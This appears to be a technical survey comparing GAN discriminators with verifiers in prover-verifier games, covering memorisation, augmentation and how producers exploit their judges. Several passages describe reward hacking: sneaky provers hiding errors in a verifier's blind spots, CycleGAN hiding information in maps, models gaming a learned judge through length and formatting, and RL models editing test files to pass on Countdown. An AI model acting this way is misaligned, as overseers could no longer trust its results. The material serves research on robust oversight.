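The formula for the optimal discriminator, $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, uses the full distribution of real images, but training uses only a sample. If the sample is 5,000 photographs of faces, the training loss treats them as the whole distribution and gives every other image zero probability. The best discriminator for this sample therefore outputs nearly 1 for the 5,000 photographs and 0 for everything else. Even a generator that matched the true distribution of faces perfectly would score 0 on every new face.

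Real discriminators can come close to this. In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BigGAN, an image GAN, on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny photographs. The discriminator's accuracy soon reached nearly 100% on its training images but fell below 30% on held-out images, which is worse than guessing. Presumably it classified unfamiliar photographs as fake. Even with all 50,000 images, the gap between the two accuracies kept growing during training.

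A much larger data set doesn't necessarily close the gap. In 2018, BigGAN's developers ran the same check on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Their discriminator correctly classified more than 98% of the training images but only 50% to 55% of the held-out ones, which is close to chance. They concluded that it had memorised the training set, and they considered this compatible with its job of giving the generator a useful signal. BigGAN was the leading image generator of its day, so a discriminator can fail this test and still train a good generator.

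A comment on the LessWrong post *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize* doubts that literal memorising explains how discriminators work. The discriminator has far fewer parameters than the training set has bytes, so it can't store the images exactly. BigGAN also trained stably on JFT-300M, a set of about 300 million images. At 2,048 images per update, 500,000 updates amount to only 3.4 passes through that set, which leaves little opportunity to learn individual images. These are good reasons to doubt that the discriminator stores exact copies, but the result on ImageNet still means that it relied on something specific to its training images.

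### How much data is enough?

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces. In every run, the Fréchet Inception distance fell at first as the images improved. Then it began to rise, and it did so sooner when there were fewer training images.

The discriminator's raw outputs suggest why. The scores of real and generated images overlapped at first but drifted apart as training went on, and the images began to get worse around when the overlap was running out. Held-out photographs increasingly scored like generated images. The gradients that reached the generator also became very simple. The discriminator came to depend on a few features, which the generator could reproduce in images that otherwise made no sense.

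The table gives the Fréchet Inception distance that Zhao and colleagues report for different numbers of faces. Karras and colleagues developed one remedy, ADA, and Zhao and colleagues developed the other, DiffAugment.

| Training images | StyleGAN2 | With ADA | With DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.16 | 5.46 | 5.05 |
| 10,000 | 14.75 | 8.13 | 7.86 |
| 5,000 | 26.60 | 10.96 | 10.45 |
| 1,000 | 62.16 | 21.29 | 25.66 |

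Going from 30,000 images to 1,000 makes the distance ten times as large for plain StyleGAN2 and about four times as large with ADA.

Karras and colleagues found that shrinking the discriminator generally made the images worse without preventing overfitting. Prover–verifier games use small verifiers for reasons other than preventing memorisation, and this result suggests that small size alone may not prevent it.

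### Measuring overfitting while training runs

Both remedies rely on data augmentation, which means applying random transformations such as shifts, rotations and colour changes so that the discriminator rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. The right amount depends on the data. With 2,000 faces, Karras and colleagues got the best results from strong augmentation. With 140,000 (the full set plus mirror images), every type of augmentation did harm. They therefore wanted the training program to adjust the strength itself, and for that it needed a measure of overfitting. They proposed two, both based on the discriminator's raw output, which is positive when it considers an image more likely real than generated. Let $a$ be the average output for training photographs, $b$ for held-out photographs and $c$ for generated images. The first measure is

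$$r_v = \frac{a - b}{a - c}$$

This measure of memorisation is 0 if held-out real images score the same on average as training images, and 1 if they score the same as generated images. If the average scores are 2 for training images, 0.5 for held-out images and −1.5 for generated images, the measure is (2 − 0.5)/(2 − (−1.5)) = 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. Its drawback is that it requires setting aside real images when they are already scarce.

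The second measure, $r_t$, is the average sign of the discriminator's scores on training images only, counting +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. If a fraction $q$ of the scores are positive, $r_t$ is $2q - 1$. A discriminator that can't tell real from generated images gives about half the training images a positive score, so $r_t$ is near 0. If every training image gets a positive score, $r_t$ is 1.

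Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) adjusts the probability $p$ of applying each transformation to keep $r_t$ near 0.6. Training begins with $p = 0$. After every four batches of 64 images, ADA computes $r_t$ over those 256 images. If $r_t$ is above 0.6, meaning that more than 80% of the training images have positive scores, ADA raises $p$ by about 0.0005, and if $r_t$ is below 0.6, it lowers $p$ by the same amount. This worked better than the best fixed value of $p$ Karras and colleagues found, because a fixed value tends to be too strong early in training and too weak later.

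### When a transformation leaks into the images

If only the real images in a GAN's training data are transformed, the generator learns to imitate the transformations, because the discriminator never sees an untransformed real image. Zhao and colleagues tried this with BigGAN on CIFAR-10, using colour changes, shifts and blanked-out squares. The Fréchet Inception distance worsened from 9.59 to 49.38, and the generated images had strange colours and square holes.

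Transforming both real and generated images, but only while training the discriminator, gave an even worse distance of 126.96. The discriminator became more than 90% accurate on transformed images but recognised fewer than 10% of the untransformed fakes. Since the generator's updates used untransformed images, it could fool the discriminator without improving. DiffAugment therefore transforms every image that the discriminator sees, including during the generator's updates. This reduced the distance to 8.59. The transformations must be differentiable so that the gradient can pass back through them to the generator.

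Some transformations leak even then. The discriminator compares transformed real images with transformed generated ones, so the generator succeeds when those two distributions match. The match guarantees that the original distributions are equal only if the transformation is invertible as an operation on distributions, meaning that the original distribution can be worked out from the transformed one.

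This can fail with rotation. Suppose all the real faces are upright and the program rotates every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. A quarter of the rotated faces then point in each direction, and the same would be true if the generator produced only upside-down faces. The discriminator can't detect the difference, so nothing in training stops the generator from drawing faces upside down.

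Leaving some images alone fixes this. Suppose the program applies the random rotation with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. If a share $x_i$ of the images has orientation $i$ beforehand, the share afterwards is

$$x_i' = (1-p)\,x_i + \frac{p}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x_i = \frac{x_i' - p/4}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.8$, 40% of upright faces stay upright and 20% land in each of the other orientations, whereas 40% of upside-down faces stay upside down, so the discriminator can now tell them apart. At $p = 1$ the formula divides by zero. Just below 1 it works in principle but magnifies any error in the estimated shares, by a factor of 20 at $p = 0.95$. In the experiments, generated faces were always the right way up when $p$ was below about 0.85, and Karras and colleagues suggest staying below 0.8.

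The transformation of a single image doesn't have to be reversible. Replacing 90% of images with solid black is safe, because the remaining images still follow the original distribution. The uniform rotation isn't safe, even though it keeps all the detail in every picture.

### What augmentation can't rescue

Even ADA did not work well with 2,000 faces. The images began to get worse once $p$ passed about 0.5, but the controller kept raising it until it was close to 1, above the safe limit. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) tested the two remedies on sets as small as about 100 images. The table gives the paper's Fréchet Inception distances for StyleGAN2.

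| Training images | No augmentation | ADA | DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,451 faces | 18.43 | 12.24 | 11.44 |
| 1,127 faces | 183.98 | 16.67 | 42.83 |
| 119 faces | 207.88 | 37.71 | 53.83 |
| 1,200 scenes | 90.56 | 59.79 | 62.86 |
| 120 scenes | 274.14 | 233.99 | 250.88 |

The gains on small sets of faces look large, but De Mitri and colleagues still saw mode collapse in the augmented models trained on 119 faces. Augmentation made no visible difference on a set of 120 scenes, which vary more than faces. It can also make results worse. Adding DiffAugment to BigGAN on the 119 faces raised the distance from 278.97 to 390.61.

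Starting from a pretrained model helps about as much as augmentation. Karras and colleagues trained on 1,336 faces from works of art and measured the kernel inception distance, a similar measure that is more reliable for small sets. Multiplied by 1,000, it was 35.66 when they trained from scratch, 2.41 with ADA, 3.16 when they started from a GAN trained on photographs of faces, and 0.81 with both. Language-model verifiers also start from pretrained models, so the results with pretraining are more relevant to them. On small sets, though, the pretrained GANs reached reasonable quality quickly but still got worse as training continued, unless the researchers also used ADA.

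### What could a verifier memorise?

In a GAN, the generator can produce unlimited samples, but the set of real images is fixed. In a prover–verifier game, the prover can keep writing both correct and wrong solutions, so only computing power limits the number of labelled examples of each kind. The set of problems is still finite, however, and each has one right answer.

Suppose the answer to training problem 17 is 45. A verifier that has memorised this can accept every solution that ends in 45 and reject all others, however many new solutions the prover writes. It would be perfectly accurate on its training problems without checking any reasoning. This is the trivial verifier from the yes-or-no game, except that it remembers the answers instead of working them out. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers on roughly 50,000 problems. At about ten bits each, the answers would fit in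 some 60 kilobytes, though the verifier would need more space to recognise each problem.

A verifier could also memorise individual solutions if it trained on them repeatedly. Or it could learn how a particular prover phrases correct and wrong solutions, and then misjudge solutions from a prover that writes differently.

Several choices by Kirchner and colleagues make memorising less useful or less likely. The most important is that they train the prover and the verifier on separate problems. If the two models shared problems, a verifier that had memorised the answers would reject every wrong solution from the sneaky prover and look perfectly sound. With separate problems, memorised answers don't help the verifier score the prover's solutions, so a verifier that had learned nothing else would be easy to fool.

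The 100,000 synthetic problems also help, since a larger set of problems is harder to memorise. Kirchner and colleagues added them so that a lack of data would not limit training. A language model wrote these problems, so some of the recorded answers may be wrong, but in a preliminary check, verifiers trained on synthetic problems did not differ significantly in test accuracy from those trained on real ones.

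Finally, they kept the number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training the same in every round. Each round starts from the original weights, so the verifier's exposure to its problems doesn't build up over the rounds. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, keeps training on the same images for the whole run.

The separation isn't perfect. Before the game began, the researchers fine-tuned the prover on mathematical text that included some of the original training problems. They also divided the problems at random, so any near-copies in the synthetic set could have ended up on both sides of the split.

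### Has anyone measured it?

No published work seems to compare a co-trained verifier's accuracy on its training problems with its accuracy on held-out ones. Kirchner and colleagues' balanced best-of-$n$ test used held-out problems, so the verifiers' rising accuracy on it can't come from memorised answers. But they don't report the same figure for the training problems, so the size of the gap is unknown.

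BigGAN's check would be easy to adapt, and a few extra comparisons could separate the different things a verifier might memorise.

| Compare accuracy on | With accuracy on | A drop would suggest that the verifier memorised |
|---|---|---|
| The solutions it trained on | New solutions to the same problems | Individual solutions |
| New solutions to training problems | Solutions to new problems by the same prover | Answers |
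| Solutions to new problems by the same prover | Solutions to those problems by another prover | One prover's phrasing |

The solutions in each comparison should be about equally hard to judge, or the drop could have another cause.

Only one of ADA's two measures, $r_v$, would be useful here. The other, $r_t$, uses confidence as a sign of overfitting, so a good verifier would look badly overfitted even if it had memorised nothing.

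Two recent experiments come close to the missing measurement. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to check mathematical answers. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 0.68 to 0.73. But when a model was trained against this verifier for a long time, its reward rose sharply without a matching improvement in its mathematics. On one data set, using the fine-tuned verifier lowered the model's performance from 58.7 to 55.5. This shows that good accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough to make a verifier reliable to train against. It isn't evidence of memorising, because the verifier did not change during that training and the paper attributes the failure to the model exploiting it.

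The other experiment, in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), measured a gap in the prover. A model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can formally check whether a program meets its specification. The model's average reward was lower on held-out problems than on its training problems, which is consistent with overfitting. A formal checker follows fixed rules and has no training data to memorise, so the gap came from the model that wrote the programs. A GAN's generator has no close equivalent of this problem, because it can always draw new random noise as input. In a prover–verifier game, both models could overfit at once, and a falling reward on held-out problems would not show which one was responsible. A test of the verifier should therefore keep the prover fixed.

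### Does the verdict survive rewording?

Rewording is another way to test for memorising, because a judge that has learned particular phrasings may change its verdict when they change. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* on reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's responses. They took pairs of better and worse responses from an existing benchmark and applied 28 transformations that should leave the ranking unchanged, including paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. All ten leading reward models became substantially less accurate, and some did worse than chance on some transformations. Among the seven that score each response separately, the one that was best on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

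Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own to ignore wording. If $s$ is the correct score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of the response, the training minimises

$$\big(R(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y) - R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

The second term, with weight $\alpha = 10$, penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows how often the model gave the better response the higher score.

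| Type of prompt | Standard training, original | Standard, transformed | Paraphrase training, original | Paraphrase, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training somewhat reduced accuracy on the original pairs but improved it on the transformed ones, except for safety. The benefit extended to transformations very different from paraphrasing, and the model's training data contained no explicit examples of mathematics or code.

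Ordinary paraphrasing accounts for little of the drop for mathematics and code. It lowered the standard model's accuracy there by 4.9 points, compared with 21.9 for the other transformations, some of which are deliberately misleading. One adds the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reproduced the benchmark, also notes that the more natural transformations may not perfectly preserve meaning. A drop doesn't prove memorising either, since a model can fail because the text looks unfamiliar. The models tested were fixed reward models, and no one seems to have run such a test on a verifier trained against a prover.

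Training a verifier on paraphrases should be simpler than augmenting a GAN's images. A correct solution stays correct when reworded, so a verifier can ignore wording and still learn the right labels. In a GAN, the same kind of training can leak augmentations into the generated images. When Karras and colleagues trained a discriminator to give an image and a shifted copy the same score, the generator began to produce shifted images.

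But a prover–verifier game that aims for readable solutions could have its own leak. If the verifier learns to give a clear solution and a clumsy paraphrase the same score, the prover earns no extra reward for the clear one. Deleting random words, as one of the 28 transformations does, could also remove a number or a "not" and make a correct solution wrong. Paraphrases that are as clear as the original would probably be the safest transformation.

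## How do generators and provers exploit what their judge looks at?

A judge that has memorised nothing can still be easy to exploit, because its score depends on only some of a sample's features. It may have a blind spot, a kind of error that hardly affects the score. Training then gives the producer little reason to remove such errors, and a producer that benefits from errors can hide them there. The judge may also rely on a shortcut, an easily detected feature that happens to go with the right label. For instance, if the good answers in its training data tend to be long, the producer can raise its score just by writing more. Fixing one problem can cause the other, because closing a blind spot means showing the judge more, while removing a shortcut usually means showing it less.

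### Traces in generated images

Classifiers can easily detect some generated images that look like photographs to people. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary image classifier to tell photographs from the output of ProGAN, an image GAN, then tested it on generators not used in its training. The table gives the classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks generated images above real ones, with chance at 50%.

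| Generator | Trained against a discriminator? | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | Yes | 100% |
| StyleGAN | Yes | 99.6% |
| StyleGAN2 | Yes | 99.1% |
| BigGAN | Yes | 84.5% |
| CRN | No | 98.2% |
| IMLE | No | 98.4% |

Wang and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper before StyleGAN2 came out. For most generators, the images that the classifier rated most obviously fake looked no worse than the others. The classifier was probably detecting low-level traces, and the average spectra of most generators' images contain regular patterns that photographs lack.

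The experiment doesn't show whether the GANs' own discriminators missed these traces. CRN and IMLE were trained without a discriminator, so the traces must come at least partly from building blocks that all these generators share. Wang and colleagues also point out that no GAN of the time trained to convergence, so the generators never learned to fool their discriminators completely. A trace could therefore survive because the discriminator missed it, because the discriminator's gradient didn't help the generator remove it, or because the generator couldn't produce anything better.

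### Faint detail as a blind spot

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the generator and the discriminator separately. They treated an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form detail that changes from one pixel to the next. The spectrum is the strength of each frequency.

To test the generator, the researchers replaced the discriminator with a loss that compared the generator's output with ten target images pixel by pixel. Some ways of enlarging an image inside the generator left a checkerboard pattern. When they added a loss sensitive to faint frequencies, the generator learned to remove the pattern. So a generator can correct at least some of its traces when the feedback penalises them enough.

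One experiment tested the discriminator without a generator by adjusting the pixels of ten images directly, following the discriminator's gradient. On artificial images with equally strong low and high frequencies, the discriminator corrected both at about the same pace. It had trouble with faint frequencies anywhere in the spectrum. Fine detail in photographs is faint, so the discriminator appears unable to detect high frequencies. The layers that shrink the image inside the discriminator also degraded its feedback, and every common way of shrinking left artifacts.

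An obvious remedy is to add a second discriminator that sees only the spectrum. Schwarz and colleagues did this with StyleGAN2, then trained a separate classifier to distinguish generated images from real ones by their spectra. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier did no better than chance.

| Images | Detection accuracy, before | After | Fréchet Inception distance, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
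| Cats | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Human faces | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The added discriminator made the spectra harder to detect in all three cases, but the images got worse by the usual measure of quality. The dog images improved most on the spectrum and lost most in quality. Matching the averaged spectrum doesn't guarantee a good picture, because very different images can have the same one.

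Discriminators can also depend too much on fine detail. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) shows examples in which a trained discriminator gave the same prediction for an image and for its high-frequency detail alone. It treats this detail as a shortcut and either filters it out of all images during training or gives the generated images the fine detail of real ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schwarz and colleagues, because a discriminator could use fine detail to reject a fake and still give poor feedback on how to correct it.

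### Hiding information in a map

Unlike the generators above, the one that Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* benefited from its traces. CycleGAN trains a network $F$ to turn aerial photographs into maps and a network $G$ to turn maps into aerial photographs. Discriminators judge whether the outputs look like real maps and real photographs. A further loss, $\|G(F(x)) - x\|$, is low when converting a photograph $x$ to a map and back closely reproduces $x$.

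$G$ recovered the original photograph almost perfectly from the map, even though a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. In one example, it restored the pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

$F$ had hidden the missing information in the map. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that changed gradually across the map had little effect. So the information was mostly in faint, fine detail, which Schwarz and colleagues later found discriminators handle badly.

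$G$ was also learning to read the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues could make $G$ produce almost any photograph they chose by making a small change to a map, and the change needed shrank during training.

A sneaky prover is similarly rewarded for exploiting its judge's blind spots, but the verifier is trained to find the errors, whereas $G$ was trained to use the hidden signal. The helpful prover and the verifier are closer to $F$ and $G$. If the helpful prover put a harmless phrase in every correct solution, the verifier could look for the phrase instead of checking the mathematics, and both would score well. The verifier could no longer rely on the phrase if a sneaky prover copied it into incorrect solutions, so the game depends on the sneaky prover learning to imitate the helpful one's writing.

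### Where sneaky provers put their errors

Kirchner and colleagues give examples of wrong solutions that their verifiers scored highly. One from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. One from the fourth round is much better, with only one faulty step. Two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it has the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

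GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the solutions fit this pattern. The worst portion of a wrong solution scored very low in every round, but the average portion scored higher in later rounds, because the sneaky prover was confining its errors to a smaller part of the solution. People working under a time limit also spotted fewer of the wrong solutions from later rounds, though this result comes from the flawed pilot study described earlier.

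The verifier still had large gaps. In another high-scoring solution from the fourth round, November has 11 days. Some of the gaps may also come from the verifier's size, because a very small model may be unable to do long division no matter how many wrong solutions it trains on. These solutions mark their calculations in a standard format that a program could read, so a calculator would catch the paint error, but it wouldn't catch the 11-day November.

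### When the judge watches the wrong blocks

Research on robots has produced some of the clearest evidence of shortcuts. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied simulated robot arms trained with GAIL, the adversarial imitation method described earlier. The discriminator compared camera images of the robot with images from 100 human demonstrations, and the robot's reward depended on how closely its images resembled theirs.

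In one task, Żołna and colleagues used an improved version of GAIL to train a robot to lift a red block, and it learned well. When they added irrelevant blue and green blocks to the table, the same method did badly. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration, so it could recognise a demonstration without using the arm's movements. The researchers checked this explanation by starting the robot's training episodes from block positions copied from the demonstrations. The discriminator could then no longer use the starting positions to tell the robot's episodes from the demonstrations, and the robot learned much better.

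The judge can rely more on a shortcut as the robot improves. Suppose the block is in the air in 50% of the expert's images and 5% of the robot's, so a raised block is ten times as common in the expert's images. Suppose also that the gripper looks dark in 90% of the expert's images and 10% of the robot's, so a dark gripper is nine times as common in the expert's. Once the robot has the block in the air in 45% of its images, a raised block is only 1.1 times as common in the expert's, but a dark gripper is still nine times as common. The judge's score now depends almost entirely on the gripper, and the robot gets hardly any reward for lifting the block more often. Żołna and colleagues tested a case like this by changing the colour of the gripper in the demonstrations, and GAIL did worse.

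Ordinary regularisation can't solve the problem because the discriminator has to detect where blocks are to tell whether the red one is in the air. Randomly changing the images raised GAIL's best reward with the extra blocks from about 5 to about 30 out of 200, which still wasn't enough.

Their own method, TRAIL, uses the first ten images of each episode. At that point neither the expert nor the robot has done anything useful, so any feature that separates the two sets of images is irrelevant to the task. If $J$ is the usual discriminator objective, TRAIL's discriminator maximises

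$$J(\text{all images}) - \mathbb{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early images} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\; J(\text{early images})$$

When the discriminator classifies at least half of the early images correctly, the second term trains it to get them wrong, so it unlearns whatever feature it was using. TRAIL's reward with the extra blocks was about 180, but it fell to about 10 without the random image changes. The method needs someone to find samples that differ only in irrelevant ways, which is easy at the start of a robot's episode but may be harder elsewhere.

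A robot can't change where the blocks start or the colour of its gripper, so a judge that relies on such features mostly makes the robot's reward uninformative. A language model controls every word its judge reads, so it can copy the feature the judge relies on and get the reward.

### Is the verifier reading the mathematics or the style?

In a prover–verifier game, the verifier's obvious shortcut is to judge a solution by which prover's style it is in, because the helpful prover writes most of the correct solutions and the sneaky prover most of the wrong ones. Suppose 95% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones are in the helpful prover's style. If a verifier compares one correct solution with one wrong one, always prefers the helpful prover's style, and guesses when the styles match, it would rank 95% of pairs correctly, which might be better than it would do by trying to check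 the mathematics.

Kirchner and colleagues trained a separate, very small discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training to tell which role had written a solution. With their preferred reward, the discriminators' AUC (the chance of ranking a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one) approached 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. With the reward that puts the role first, the two roles remained easy to tell apart in every round.

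They call the preferred reward signed relative convincingness (SRC) and the other correctness-gated convincingness (CGC). If $V$ is the verifier's score and $V'$ is the same score minus the batch average, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

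$$R_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution fits the role} \\ -2 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Take four solutions that the prover writes in its sneaky role. Their average score is zero, so $V$ and $V'$ are the same.

| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
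| Correct but clumsy | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong, with an obvious flaw | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards favour convincing wrong solutions, but these are rare early in training. When a batch has none, obviously flawed solutions score highest under CGC. The sneaky prover can therefore increase its reward quickly by producing any kind of wrong solution, and whatever style accompanies those solutions becomes more common. Under SRC, an obviously flawed solution gets no more reward than a correct one. The sneaky prover has to score above average to get a positive reward, and it is trained to convince the same verifier as the helpful prover, which probably pushes the two roles towards the same style.

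The course of training fits this explanation. Under CGC, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly and its wrong solutions became convincing more slowly than under SRC. If the two roles settled into distinct styles, as Kirchner and colleagues suspect, the verifier could fit its labels without learning to check solutions. That would also explain why the sneaky prover needed fewer and fewer steps to fool the verifier over some of the early rounds, since it only had to copy the helpful style.

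This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The discriminator could also separate the roles by spotting mathematical errors, although that seems unlikely for such a small model. An AUC near 0.5 could also arise because both roles were writing correct solutions for part of the last round, since the sneaky prover took longer to become mostly wrong in later rounds. A larger verifier could also find differences in style that the small discriminator missed. CGC may have done badly for other reasons, since the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for SRC and then reused it for CGC. A direct test would vary how separable the roles are while keeping the reward the same.

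TRAIL suggests one way to do this. The two provers' correct solutions should differ only in style, so they could serve the same purpose as the robot's early images, and the verifier could be trained to give both the same score. A simpler option is to balance correct and incorrect solutions within each role as well as overall, using the helpful prover's mistakes and the sneaky prover's accidentally correct solutions. Kirchner and colleagues do not report trying either option. The sneaky prover would produce few correct solutions near the end of a round, but earlier checkpoints could supply more.

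### Hiding a story's length from the judge

Judges of text often use length as a shortcut. *DynaCF*, a 2026 paper on reward models, also lists formatting, signs of confidence and stock phrases among the features that can stand in for quality. VARL's discriminator relied heavily on length until Damani and colleagues gave it short descriptions of the stories instead of the full text.

If $\phi(y)$ is the description of story $y$, the discriminator now compares people and model by how often they produce each description $z$:

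$$\pi(z \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,\phi(y) = z} \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes story $y$ for prompt $x$. All stories with the same description count together. This removes length as a shortcut, but it also creates a blind spot for everything the description leaves out. If two stories have the same description and one is full of clumsy sentences, the discriminator can't prefer the better one. In VARL the separate preference model still reads the stories, so it can penalise clumsy writing.

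The same remedy would be riskier for a verifier, because a summary of a mathematical solution might leave out the one line that contains the error, and the sneaky prover would learn to put its errors in such lines. Rewriting the solution in a neutral style while keeping every step would be safer, as long as the rewriting model didn't correct any mistakes.

### Fixed judges and judges that keep learning

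A shortcut does more damage when the judge can't adapt to it. Ye and colleagues tested this with GAD, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's responses. For comparison, they trained a discriminator for two epochs on output from a student that had finished its warm-up, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, very unlike the teacher's. This did not happen at any point in the run when the discriminator kept training.

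The frozen discriminator had presumably seen few very long student responses, so it had not learned that they were bad. A discriminator that keeps training is trained on them as soon as the student starts writing them. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports a similar result from two matched runs. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens against a frozen discriminator, but only from 553 to 648 against one that kept learning. The paper limits its claim to the failure seen in these runs and notes that reward and length can remain correlated even when the discriminator keeps learning.

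GAD's own results suggest that the student may still have exploited length to some extent. On the main test, the 14-billion-parameter student's responses averaged 322 tokens before training, close to the teacher's 329, but 439 after GAD. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its responses had an acceptable length, so GAD's final lengths probably look better than they otherwise would. The comparison with the frozen discriminator is still convincing because it covers the whole course of training.

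Kirchner's verifier stays fixed for thousands of steps at a time. Exploitation within a round is useful in this design because the solutions that fool one verifier become training data for the next. The drawback is that the last verifier never trains on the exploits found against it.

#### Cheating on Countdown

Damani and colleagues also tested whether a learned judge can protect a fixed checking program. In their version of Countdown, the model has to reach a target number using three or four given numbers. It returns a solution file and a test file, and is supposed to leave the test file unchanged. The training reward comes from running the solution against the returned test file, so the model can cheat by editing the test. To measure cheating, they also ran each solution against the original test file and counted the solutions that passed only the edited one.

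Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating more than 96% of the time, both without a KL penalty and with one weighted at 0.001 or 0.01. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to its starting point, but Damani and colleagues suggest that a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, so the penalty barely differs between them. With VARL's discriminator, which receives both files, cheating fell to 1%.

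With the discriminator, the cheating rate rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to near zero. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign of the model's own work. Multiplying the discriminator's score by the test result also mattered. When they added the two instead, a cheating answer still earned the reward for passing the test, however low the discriminator's score was.

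The result is better than theory predicts. A tenth of the demonstrations were examples of cheating, so an ideal discriminator shouldn't reject cheating completely. The table uses the formula for the optimal discriminator, assuming it only distinguishes cheating from honest answers.

| Share of the model's accepted answers that cheat | Ideal score for cheating | Ideal score for honest answers |
|---|---|---|
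| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |

At a cheating rate of 1%, the ideal discriminator would reward cheating, because cheating would be more common in the demonstrations than in the model's output. Training should then have pushed the rate back up. Perhaps the real discriminator adapted slowly to the change, or the model cheated so rarely by then that the policy gradient had almost no examples of cheating to reinforce. Either way, the low rate may depend partly on when training stopped. Damani and colleagues say that VARL won't always prevent this kind of cheating, and that it needs demonstrations of good behaviour.

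### Measuring progress with a different judge

A generator's or prover's training score is a poor measure of its progress. If the judge is fixed, the score can rise because the model is exploiting a shortcut. If the judge is also learning, the same score can mean different things at different points in training, and a flat curve could mean that both models are improving or that neither is. Measuring progress therefore requires a separate metric that isn't used in training.

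*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a language model to write the next turn of a conversation, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge. The model learned to exploit the judge by writing very long turns, repeating what the other speaker had said, and offering several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in training.

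A judge used to evaluate a model must not also be used to train it. In the experiments on StyleGAN2, adding a spectral discriminator made the spectra of the generated dog images much harder to detect as fake, but the images got worse. Measuring quality by the spectrum would have shown a large improvement. Choosing checkpoints by the same judge's scores is a milder form of this problem. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o's grades both to select checkpoints and to report results, so their human graders are an important second check. Damani and colleagues trained the story writer on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's preferences and evaluated it with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, using a different prompt.

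Separate judges have blind spots too. Wang and colleagues' classifier detected StyleGAN2 images almost perfectly but did no better than chance on faces reshaped in Photoshop. Two language models may also share weaknesses, especially if they come from the same family.

Comparing a prover's answers with known answers to held-out problems is the best way to measure correctness, but it doesn't measure whether people can follow the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as those from the prover before training, although the trained prover solved many more problems.

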